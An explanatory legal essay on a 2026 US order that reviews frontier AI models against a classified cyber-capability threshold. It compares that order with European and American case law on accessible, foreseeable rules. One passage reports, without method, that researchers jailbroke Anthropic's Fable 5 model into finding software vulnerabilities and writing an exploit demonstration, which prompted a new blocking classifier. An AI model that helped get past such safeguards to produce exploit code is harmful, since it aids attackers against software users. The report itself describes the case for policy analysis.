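# Secret criteria for governing AI models and the legal requirements of accessibility and foreseeability

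## The secret criteria used for frontier AI models

In 2026 the United States government set up a framework for reviewing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models before their developers release them. Officials select the models by measuring their capabilities, but have not published the measure they use. Many legal systems require that the people a rule affects be able to find out what it says, which lawyers call accessibility. They also require the rule to be precise enough for those people to predict its consequences to a reasonable degree, with advice if they need it, which lawyers call foreseeability. A secret criterion makes both requirements harder to meet, though not always equally. A developer may know that a rule exists and roughly what it is about, but have no way to tell whether the rule will cover its next model.

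A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what the technology can do. Because that limit moves, the term has no fixed technical meaning. In 2026 it covered the largest general-purpose models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Officials worried most about the models' skill at finding flaws in software, because whoever finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. The same worry had led Anthropic in April to offer its new model Mythos first to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

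### Measuring a model and drawing a line

A capability evaluation is a procedure for finding out what a model can do. The evaluator gives the model tasks under set conditions and scores the results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which allows evaluators to compare models. A model that gets one attempt at each task, no tools and ten minutes will usually score lower than the same model with fifty attempts, a command line and a day, so a score means little to someone who does not know how the evaluator obtained it. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a model becomes subject to review or restriction.

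Information is classified when a government formally marks it as secret because its disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 set three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) based on how much damage officials would expect from disclosure. Readers need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see the material, and passing it to anyone else can be a crime. An agency can also leave a document unpublished without classifying it, and may then show it to whomever it likes.

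To see what a government might publish and what it might withhold, suppose that an agency wants to review models that could break into computer networks by themselves, and that it builds a test for this. The test below is invented, but its design is ordinary. Its criterion has five layers:

1. The rule's existence and whom it covers. Any developer whose model reaches the agency's line for network intrusion should submit the model for review before release.
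2. The kind of capability measured. The agency measures whether a model can take control of a company's network from the open internet, without human help.
3. The threshold value. A model reaches the line if it takes control of at least 12 of 40 simulated networks.
4. The test tasks and scoring. These are the 40 networks themselves, the flaws that the agency has planted in each, the tools and the 24 hours that the model gets per network, and the rule that a partial break-in counts for nothing.
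5. The result for a given model. One developer's new model takes control of 14 networks, so it has crossed the threshold.

The agency can publish some of these layers and keep the others secret. If it publishes the first three, a developer knows what the agency fears and what the threshold is, and can build an imitation of the test. But the imitation would use different networks and might give 9 or 17 where the agency's test gives 14. A developer that learns only its model's result knows that the agency will want to review the model, but not how a slightly weaker model would have fared.

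### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order behind the American reviews on June 2, 2026. An executive order is a presidential directive to federal agencies, not a statute, and it can impose duties on private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives the President that power. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's signals-intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a way of measuring models and a framework for reviewing them. They were to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

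Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to create and maintain a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The kind of capability (layer 2) is therefore public, but only as the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities". This could mean spotting a flaw, writing the code that exploits it, or running an attack from start to finish, and models differ in how well they do each. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who otherwise thought the order a step in the right direction, complained to PBS in June that the way the NSA would pick models was vague.

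The test tasks and scoring (layer 4) are plainly part of the classified process. It is less clear whether the threshold value (layer 3) is classified too. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) and The Next Web both describe it as classified, but the order's wording is ambiguous. The word "classified" comes before "benchmarking process", and the threshold is mentioned later in the sentence. That later wording could describe part of what the classified process does or a separate task for the agencies. If it is a separate task, the agencies could publish the number without declassifying anything. They have not published it, so developers are in the same position under either reading.

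The same clause provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". "Assessments" most naturally means the results for particular models (layer 5). The clause does not provide for sharing the tasks or the threshold, and the agencies decide what is appropriate. A developer that receives nothing cannot compel disclosure, because section 5(c) rules out any right, "substantive or procedural", that a party could enforce against the government.

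Clause 3(a) assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. Grammatically, this phrase refers to setting the threshold. Fortune (2026) takes it to include designation, the official decision that a particular model has crossed the threshold. That reading makes sense because someone must make that decision and the order names nobody else. Section 3 contains no deadline for a designation, no duty to give reasons and no appeal.

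Clause 3(b), which concerns the voluntary framework, does not contain the word "classified". The agencies are to design the framework "with AI developers", who could then ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. This is the closest the order comes to an advance determination, meaning an official answer before release on whether a particular model falls under the rule. Developers could also give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days, under terms that protect their confidential information and intellectual property, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early. Official access before release was not new. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements called for Anthropic and OpenAI to give the National Institute of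 Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, their major new models before and after public release.

The order's 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. A model could therefore spend up to 30 days with the government and then a further period with the partners, which the order does not limit, before the public sees it.

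Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary in practice; Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime". Clause 3(c) also applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of these powers ten days after the signing.

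### Events from June to December 2026

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduced. The requirement included "deemed exports", American export law's term for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, threatened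 "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The document was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence. Such letters are confidential, and this one stayed secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Just Security describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, but applying one to an AI model was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal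 grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. A customer of Anthropic has challenged the letter in court.

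The letter contained very little that could serve as a criterion. It named two models and a general danger but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Anthropic wrote that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards.

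The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but if it is right, whatever standard the department applied on June 12 would also have covered models that stayed on sale throughout. An anonymous source close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved its release. If this single account is accurate, the developer passed one official evaluation and, three days after launch, was held to a different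 standard that it had never seen.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision in a letter of June 18, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the requirement. They also asked what guidance other developers could rely on to judge whether their own systems might face the same requirement.

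Lutnick relaxed the requirement in stages. A second letter, on June 26, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. The letter credited the company with a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards" but, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted, did not describe them. Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. A third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and had offered the government earlier access to future models.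 Press accounts of the three letters mention no capability or safety threshold that Fable 5 failed to meet on June 12 but met on June 30.

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called the partners government-approved, but OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said that it had limited the launch to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request and had told the government who they were. The company called this a short-term step and said it was working with officials towards "a repeatable process for future model releases". Evidently no such process existed yet. The framework under clause 3(b) was still five weeks away, and until then a request from officials was enough to decide who could use the model first.

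The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. At a meeting the next day, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the text. One official had already told Axios that the unclassified status of a document did not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported a fear in the industry that companies outside the meeting would not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. According to reports that Fortune summarised in August, the framework applies to models that are closed-source (the developer does not release the model itself for others to run), show state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. If accurate, these reports add to what is known about whom the rule covers (layer 1), but they do little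 to clarify the threshold, because "state-of-the-art" has no number attached and the level it refers to changes with every release by a competitor.

Reviews went ahead on these terms. In early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". Companies do not have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to release the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

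The fullest official description of the framework so far is an index of records that the government has withheld. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) showed that a first batch of 132 pages, released that month, was almost wholly blacked out. On October 30 the government produced the index, which lists 30 further records, all withheld in full. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) goes through the entries, which include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31.

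According to the index, the government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects properly classified information, and said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August and the wording of clause 3(b). Officials may have classified all or part of the document after the remark, or the remark may have been imprecise. The index also lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model. The earliest is dated June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials appear to have been deciding who could use certain models before they had finished the document meant to govern those decisions.

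Since then the government has made some public commitments on AI safety, but these are separate from the secret criteria. At the end of September, six companies signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as centred on independent audits and internal controls. On December 3, officials and the signatories set dates for it, including a December 31 deadline for each company to hire an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department's own testing centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, as the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found in November. Congress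 had begun asking why in August.

### Which law binds whom

Much of the case law on accessibility and foreseeability is European and does not govern the American framework. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, and the European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against them. Under the Convention, a state may restrict certain rights only by a measure "prescribed by law", which the court interprets to mean that the law must be accessible and foreseeable. This is the legality requirement. European Union law binds the Union's institutions and its 27 member states. Some of it, including the AI Act, also binds companies directly, including American developers that offer models in Europe. The NSA and the Commerce Department are bound by the US Constitution and federal statutes. The closest American counterpart to the European requirements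 is fair notice, the due process rule that nobody may be penalized under a standard they could not reasonably have known. American judges do not have to follow the European court's rulings, so the European cases bear on Executive Order 14409 only by analogy. They illustrate how courts reason when a state insists that its methods must stay secret, and they would apply directly to a European government that copied the American design.

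## Accessibility and unpublished rules

A rule can be accessible without being foreseeable. If a government published a rule that no company may release a "dangerous" model, everyone could read it, but nobody could tell which models it covered. A rule can also be precise but hidden. The government could draw its line at 12 of 40 simulated networks, as in the invented test above, and keep the document secret, which would make the rule's precision useless to developers. Hidden rules are usually unforeseeable as well, since people can hardly foresee the effect of something they have never read. The remedies differ, though, because officials can fix a hidden rule by publishing it but have to rewrite a vague one.

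In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights derived the requirements of accessibility and foreseeability from the words "prescribed by law" in the European Convention on Human Rights. The case began in 1972, when an English court banned a planned Sunday Times article about how a British company, Distillers, came to market thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. The court banned the article as contempt of court, an offence that judges had developed case by case, while families' claims against Distillers were still pending. Under the 1979 judgment, a law is "adequately accessible" if citizens can get an indication, adequate in the circumstances, of the legal rules that apply to a given case.

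A law can be accessible in this sense without appearing in an official gazette. The human rights court accepted that unwritten law could qualify and looked at what the newspaper could have known. Some of the British judges had relied on a principle against articles that prejudge a pending case, and the newspaper said this principle was new. The human rights court pointed to older judgments, a passage in a standard legal encyclopaedia and the advice the editor had received from lawyers. It had some doubts about how precisely English law had formulated the principle, but it did not doubt that the newspaper had adequate notice of it. The ban still breached the Convention because the court found it unnecessary.

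### Why rules should be public

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code, keeps it as a state secret and uses it to decide his subjects' disputes. His subjects are no better off, since they cannot act on rules they have never seen. Fuller argued that publication is justified even if only a few people read the law, because others copy those they believe to be well informed. He added that people need to see a law to criticise it, and that without publication nothing stops officials from disregarding their own rules.

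Christopher Kutz wrote *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) after the US government had relied on secret legal memoranda about interrogation and surveillance. The memoranda set out what officials could do, and ordinary citizens could stay out of trouble without reading them, so a lack of guidance cannot fully explain why such secret law is objectionable. Kutz's objection is political because citizens who do not know the law their state acts under cannot judge what it does in their name.

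Publicity therefore guides conduct, restrains officials and lets citizens judge. If officials tell only the regulated company the rules, they still provide most of the guidance. The company can plan its next model, although an investor or a start-up that officials have not yet noticed cannot plan. Officials are less restrained, however. The company can object if they depart from the rules in its own case, but it cannot see how they treat its rivals, has no reason to complain of leniency, and will need their goodwill for its next release. Citizens cannot judge at all.

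A defender of secrecy could reply that some rules are meant only for officials. Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) distinguishes rules that guide the public's behaviour from rules that guide officials' decisions, and argues that the law sometimes has good reasons to keep the two audiences apart. A capability threshold might belong in the second group, like the formula a tax authority uses to pick returns to audit, which few people regard as secret law. The comparison is fair if selection places little burden on the developer. But if selection delays a launch or decides who may use the model first, a developer needs to know the threshold to plan its business, and the rule guides conduct even if it was intended only for officials. Kutz's objection would apply in either case, since the memoranda he wrote about were also addressed to officials.

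### Rules that only some people could read

In the 1970s, British prison governors controlled prisoners' letters under the published Prison Rules and the Home Secretary's unpublished Standing Orders and Circular Instructions. The Prison Rules were general, and allowed a governor to stop any letter with "objectionable" contents. The orders and instructions were more detailed, and prohibited complaints about prison treatment and material intended for publication, among much else. Members of Parliament could consult these directives, but prisoners and the public could not. Cards in the cells explained some points to prisoners.

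The European Court of Human Rights examined 64 stopped or delayed letters in *Silver and Others v. United Kingdom* (1983). It held that the unpublished directives could help make the published Rules foreseeable, but only to the extent that the people concerned knew their contents. The government did not try to defend many of the stoppages, including those based on the unpublished bans on complaints and on material for publication. The court held that these stoppages were not "in accordance with the law".

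One of the hidden rules failed that test at first because it appeared only in the directives. It required a prisoner with a complaint about his treatment to raise it inside the prison, and wait for a final reply, before writing to a Member of Parliament about it. In November 1975 officials gave prisoners a notice that summarised the rule. In the following weeks a prisoner named Carne wrote two letters to a Member of Parliament that broke the rule, and the court accepted that stopping them was "in accordance with the law". A summary given only to prisoners was therefore enough to meet that requirement. The court still found that stopping the letters breached the Convention, because it was not necessary.

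Governors had stopped other letters because the correspondents were neither relatives nor existing friends. The court ignored the unpublished Orders, which prisoners had not seen, and still found that stopping these letters had a proper basis in law. The published Rule prohibited all such letters unless the Home Secretary gave permission, so anyone who read it would have expected a refusal. Awkwardly, this means a government that publishes a sweeping ban and grants exceptions at its discretion can meet the accessibility requirement more easily than one that writes a narrow rule and keeps it secret. The sweeping ban must still pass other tests, and this one failed because the court held that the restriction was not "necessary in a democratic society".

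Britain had changed its practice before the judgment. In July 1981, Lord Avebury asked the government to publish the directives (Hansard, 1981). He noted that the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they reached the court, had already printed large parts of them in its report. From December, the Home Office published the revised Orders on correspondence in full and moved management matters that it considered unsuitable for publication into separate Instructions. Officials had withheld the whole collection for years, but they were able to separate the rules that prisoners needed from the administrative detail.

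The court expects more initiative from companies than from prisoners. Groppera Radio, a Swiss company, broadcast into Switzerland from a mountain in Italy. In 1983 the Swiss government prohibited cable operators from relaying broadcasts from stations that did not comply with international radio regulations. The regulations ran to more than a thousand pages, and Switzerland's official collection of laws printed only two of their numbered provisions. But it explained that readers could consult or obtain the rest at the telecommunications authority's head office in Berne or through the International Telecommunication Union in Geneva.

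The European Court of Human Rights held in *Groppera Radio AG and Others v. Switzerland* (1990) that this was sufficient. How accessible a rule must be depends on its content, its field, and the number and status of the people it addresses. These rules were highly technical and mainly for specialists, and a company that wanted to broadcast across a border could be expected to look them up, with advisers if necessary. In a separate opinion, one judge agreed that a state need not print every technical provision in its gazette if people can get hold of it, but objected that nobody had clarified what these provisions meant for the broadcasts in question.

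The whole court made a similar distinction two months later in *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990). Autronic, a company that sold dish aerials, wanted to demonstrate one at a trade fair by showing Soviet television from a satellite. The Swiss authorities refused permission because the Soviet Union had not consented. The European Court of Human Rights found the rules accessible enough for their specialised public, but doubted whether they counted as "law", because the national provisions did not indicate exactly which criteria officials were to use in deciding licence applications. The judges left that question open and ruled for Autronic because the refusal was unnecessary. The same doubt may arise with AI if a specialist can obtain every document that exists and none of them contains a licensing criterion.

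Most of these rulings treat accessibility as a matter of notice to the complainant, but some judges have wanted more. *Landvreugd v. Netherlands* (2002) concerned a 14-day order banning a man from part of central Amsterdam. The majority thought it sufficient that the case law interpreting the relevant statute was public. A joint dissent replied that an interpretation is no substitute for the text. It also made Fuller's point about restraint, that public access lets people check how officials use their powers.

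*Shimovolos v. Russia* (2011) concerned a secret police database. Russian police kept a list of potential extremists and received an alert whenever someone on it bought a train or plane ticket. In 2007 they used the list to stop Shimovolos, a human rights activist, on a trip to Samara, where the opposition had planned a rally. An unpublished ministerial order had created the list, and the government refused to give the court a copy because the order was confidential. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the public could not learn the grounds for listing a person, which authorities could do it, how long a listing lasted or what controls existed against abuse. The court required the state to make the minimum safeguards public, an idea that later surveillance cases develop, but it did not require Russia to warn people that they were on the list.

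### Publication in European Union law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, takes a more formal approach. The EU treaties require the Union to publish its regulations in the Official Journal. In *Skoma-Lux* (2007), Czech customs had fined a wine importer under EU customs rules. The Czech Republic had joined the Union in May 2004, but the Official Journal had not yet printed the rules in Czech. The authorities argued that the text was available online and that an experienced international trader should have known it. The court held that the state could not enforce unpublished obligations against individuals, even if those individuals could have learned of them by other means. However, the customs rules remained valid, and the Czech authorities did not in general have to reopen decisions that had become final.

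*Heinrich* (2009) concerned a rule that the EU had deliberately kept secret. Security staff in Vienna had kept an airline passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, off a flight because he had a tennis racquet in his cabin baggage. The list of banned articles was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation. The European Court of Justice ruled that an unpublished regulation has no binding force to the extent that it seeks to impose obligations on individuals. A parent regulation allowed officials to keep certain security measures confidential but, according to the court's summary of the judgment, not changes to the list of prohibited articles. If the annex had changed that list, the regulation would have been invalid for that reason alone. The judgment leaves room for confidential instructions to airports and screeners, since these impose no obligations on passengers.

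Executive Order 14409 would raise the same question, because its wording does not make clear whether the threshold is classified along with the tests. A court that followed *Heinrich* would not assume that a power to keep the tests secret includes a power to keep the threshold secret.

The rules at issue in a long dispute about cigarettes come closest to the design of an AI evaluation. An EU directive limits the tar in the smoke of a cigarette to 10 milligrams and sets similar limits for nicotine and carbon monoxide. In terms of the five layers, the threshold value is public but the test is not. For the method of measurement, the directive refers to standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body that sells its documents, and the Official Journal has never printed those standards.

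The choice of test can decide whether a cigarette meets the legal tar limit. Smokers partly cover the tiny ventilation holes in filters with their lips and fingers, but the ISO method leaves the holes open. DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the Dutch public health institute measured up to 26 times the permitted tar when it covered the holes. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking among young people asked the food and product safety authority to enforce the limits using a more realistic method. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court.

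The Court of Justice held that the ISO method was valid and bound cigarette manufacturers but, because it was unpublished, did not bind the public generally, including the foundation, according to its press release *Filter cigarettes* (2022). Manufacturers could obtain the standards through national standards bodies. The ruling left legal scholars unsure what followed from it, and Maastricht University's *Transparency and legal certainty of the references to international standards* called the reasoning "purposefully elusive" on the core issues. Nicholas Emiliou, an Advocate General (a legal adviser to the court), later set out two possible readings. According to TabakNee's *Advocate General of the EU Court*, the restrictive reading let a national court use another method only if the manufacturers had no access to the standards, while the broad reading let it do so if anyone else, such as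 the foundation, had no access. The Rotterdam court sided with the foundation and rejected the ISO method. The authority and several tobacco companies appealed, and the case returned to the Court of Justice.

In April 2026 the Court of Justice agreed with the foundation that it was entitled to see the standards, because it had to be able to check whether cigarettes met the limits. The court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), states that access must be general, effective, free of charge and non-discriminatory, and that the Union must pay for it. However, the court ruled against the foundation on the facts. Everyone in the case had seen the official and authentic version, so the foundation could not rely on non-publication to demand a different test. The court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) distinguishes access, which people protected by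 a law need in order to check compliance, from enforceability, which concerns the conditions under which a standard binds those subject to it.

This is hard to reconcile with *Skoma-Lux*, where it made no difference that the importer could have found the rules. The most likely explanation is that the cases differ in which part of the law was missing. The Union had published the tobacco directive's obligation, its limits and the names of the standards, so only the technical procedure was missing from the Official Journal. For the Czech importer and the Austrian passenger, the Union had not properly published the obligations themselves.

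The right of access grew out of an earlier case about product standards. Two non-profit organisations had asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. The Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024). A company can in theory ignore many harmonised standards and show that its product is safe in another way. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law site, explains that this is so difficult in practice that the judges treated the standards as specifying rights and obligations. According to *Is it really all about the money*, an article on European standardisation, the court first recognised in 2012 that nominally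 voluntary standards could have mandatory effects. A government therefore could not settle whether its AI review was mandatory in effect just by calling it voluntary.

The ruling did not oblige the Union to publish every standard. It required only that the Commission give free access to people who ask for it, a professor at University College London told Euronews (2024). The Advocate General, Laila Medina, had argued for publication in the Official Journal, IEU Monitoring reported. The standards bodies also kept their intellectual property, and CEN and CENELEC (2026), which write most harmonised standards, welcomed the April judgment because it left copyright protection untouched.

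### An unpublished threshold and an unpublished test

A European government or the EU might one day make model reviews compulsory and publish only a phrase such as "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer that brought a case to the European Court of Human Rights would first have to show that the review interfered with a Convention right. *Autronic* would help, because the court held in that case that freedom of expression protects companies and covers the means of transmitting information as well as its content. Whether that protection extends to releasing an AI model is a new question.

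If officials showed one developer both the threshold and the test method in confidence, the developer would probably have no complaint about accessibility under the Convention. In *Silver*, a summary gave prisoners sufficient notice of an unpublished rule, and this developer would have the full documents and a staff of specialists. EU law would treat the two secrets differently. The test method resembles the ISO standards, so it could bind a developer that had seen the authentic version, provided that a published law set the threshold and referred to the method. An unpublished threshold looks more like the list of banned articles in *Heinrich*, and under the reasoning in *Skoma-Lux* it would not bind even a developer that knew it.

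The 2026 ruling depended on access to an official text. A spoken account, like the one Anthropic said it received about the jailbreak in June, gives a company no text to check or cite in court. A briefing can also explain the procedure but omit the criterion, so the companies that met White House officials on August 4 may have learned a good deal about the framework without learning the threshold.

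A developer that has had no briefing has a much stronger complaint. Groppera Radio could have consulted the rules at an office in Berne, but officials will not release a classified threshold to a developer that asks for it, however expert the developer is. The government's best answer would come from *Sunday Times*, where it was enough that the newspaper could foresee a risk of breaking the law. A company with one of the strongest coding models in the world can infer from the words "advanced cyber capabilities" that officials may want to see it. The answer is less convincing for a company whose model might fall on either side of the line. *Sunday Times* also differs because English judges had left the contempt rule somewhat unclear to everyone, whereas here officials would have an exact rule and withhold it.

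Selective briefing would also be a problem in EU law, because access has to be general and non-discriminatory. A briefed company could train a model to finish just below the threshold or plan a launch around the review, while an unbriefed competitor would have to guess. On the restrictive reading of the 2022 cigarette judgment, a court may accept another method if the regulated company itself has no access to the official one, so an unbriefed developer might be able to offer its own evaluation as evidence that its model is not covered. That would help only if the threshold were public, because the developer would otherwise have nothing to compare its score with.

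The public that depends on a model would find more support in the case law of the EU Court of Justice than in that of the European Court of Human Rights. In Convention cases, the Human Rights Court mostly considers whether the restricted person had notice, and a hospital that uses a model is not the party under review. *Shimovolos*, however, requires a state to publish the basic safeguards around a secret power. The American order would meet part of that requirement, since it names the official responsible for the determination and limits the government's early access to 30 days. But section 3 provides no appeal and no published control against misuse.

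The anti-smoking foundation, by contrast, won a right of access although it sold no cigarettes and the limits imposed no obligations on it. It represented people whom the directive was meant to protect. A hospital or an electricity company could similarly argue that a review of hacking capabilities exists to protect it, and that it must be able to check whether the models on sale fall below the threshold. This argument is stronger for people who fear an attack than for people who want to use a delayed model. The Anthropic customer that went to court over the June letter wanted access to the product, an interest that a cybersecurity review is not meant to protect.

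Both rulings on access also dealt with documents that standards bodies withheld to protect copyright and income. Under the EU's regulation on access to documents, a strong enough public interest can outweigh such commercial interests. But officials must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of the benefits of openness. The public would therefore be unlikely to obtain the test tasks if officials could show that releasing them would help attackers. Officials would have to justify withholding the threshold value separately, because a number alone contains no instructions for breaking into a network.

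Even so, the cigarette dispute is a reason for caution about briefing only the industry. Tobacco companies knew how the official machine measured smoke, and they had put the holes in the filters. Members of the public, who might have objected that nobody smokes the way the machine does, could read the method only if they bought the standards. Confidential briefings on an AI test would similarly inform companies that have a reason to design around the test, while leaving out people who have a reason to ask whether it measures the right thing.

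## Foreseeability and how well a developer can predict the outcome

A developer that has read a rule may still be unable to predict how officials will apply it to its next model. The foreseeability half of the *Sunday Times* test requires only a reasonable degree of predictability, with advice if necessary. The European Court of Human Rights thought certainty was unattainable and warned that very exact laws can become too rigid to keep pace with changing circumstances. Many laws are therefore somewhat vague, and people learn what they mean from how courts and officials apply them.

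### The care expected of professionals

The court explained in *Cantoni v. France* (1996) what this means for people in business. Michel Cantoni managed a supermarket in Sens, where he sold vitamin C, hydrogen peroxide, antiseptic alcohol and mineral supplements. French law allowed only pharmacists to sell medicinal products, which it defined broadly to include anything presented as treating or preventing disease. Local pharmacists instigated a prosecution, and a criminal court fined him 10,000 francs.

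Cantoni had some reason to be surprised, because French appeal courts disagreed about such products. The court in Poitiers treated vitamin C as medicinal, the courts in Colmar and Dijon did not, and the court in Douai ruled one way in 1987 and the other way in 1988. The European Commission of Human Rights concluded by fifteen votes to nine that the definition was too imprecise for a criminal law.

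The court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that general definitions often leave grey areas, and found this tolerable if the rule is clear in the large majority of cases. The decisive point was that the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, had never upheld a ruling that a product of this kind was not medicinal, since at least 1957. The human rights court expects people to take special care in assessing the risks of their profession. With a lawyer's help, Cantoni should have seen that he ran "a real risk of prosecution".

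Frontier developers are professionals in this sense, and most have better lawyers than Cantoni, a supermarket manager, did. AI officials could make the same argument as the French government, which defended its broad definition of medicines by saying that a full list was impracticable because there were thousands of products and the number changed almost daily. But a lawyer advising Cantoni could have read the statute and three decades of decisions by France's highest criminal court, while a lawyer advising a developer on the American threshold has only the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities" and no published decisions. Legal advice can clarify a difficult text, but a lawyer who has not seen the threshold knows no more about it than the client does. The European court requires less foreseeability for covert powers such as telephone tapping, where a warning would defeat the purpose, but a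 developer that hands over its own model for review is not the target of a covert operation.

### Fair notice in American law

American courts usually consider foreseeability after an agency has punished someone. *General Electric Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1995) concerned a company workshop that dismantled transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. Workers flushed the transformers with solvent, then distilled the dirty solvent to reuse some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its regulations as forbidding the distillation and fined the company $25,000. A federal appeals court accepted that the agency could read its regulations this way, but set aside the fine because the company had not received fair warning of that reading.

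The appeals court also said that a company has notice if, acting in good faith, it can identify the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. An agency can also give notice directly, for example by telling a company beforehand that a process needs a permit. The EPA's own divisions had disagreed about what the regulations meant, which weakened its case.

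In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a change in how the Commission policed indecency on American television. In its 2001 guidance, the Commission told broadcasters that a passing sexual or excretory reference was less likely to be indecent than a repeated or extended one. In 2002 and 2003, Fox broadcast two awards shows in which a celebrity swore, and ABC showed an actress's bare buttocks for about seven seconds in the police drama *NYPD Blue*. The Commission announced in 2004, in a case about another network, that a single swear word could be indecent. It then applied the new approach to the older broadcasts and fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, or nearly $1.24 million in total.

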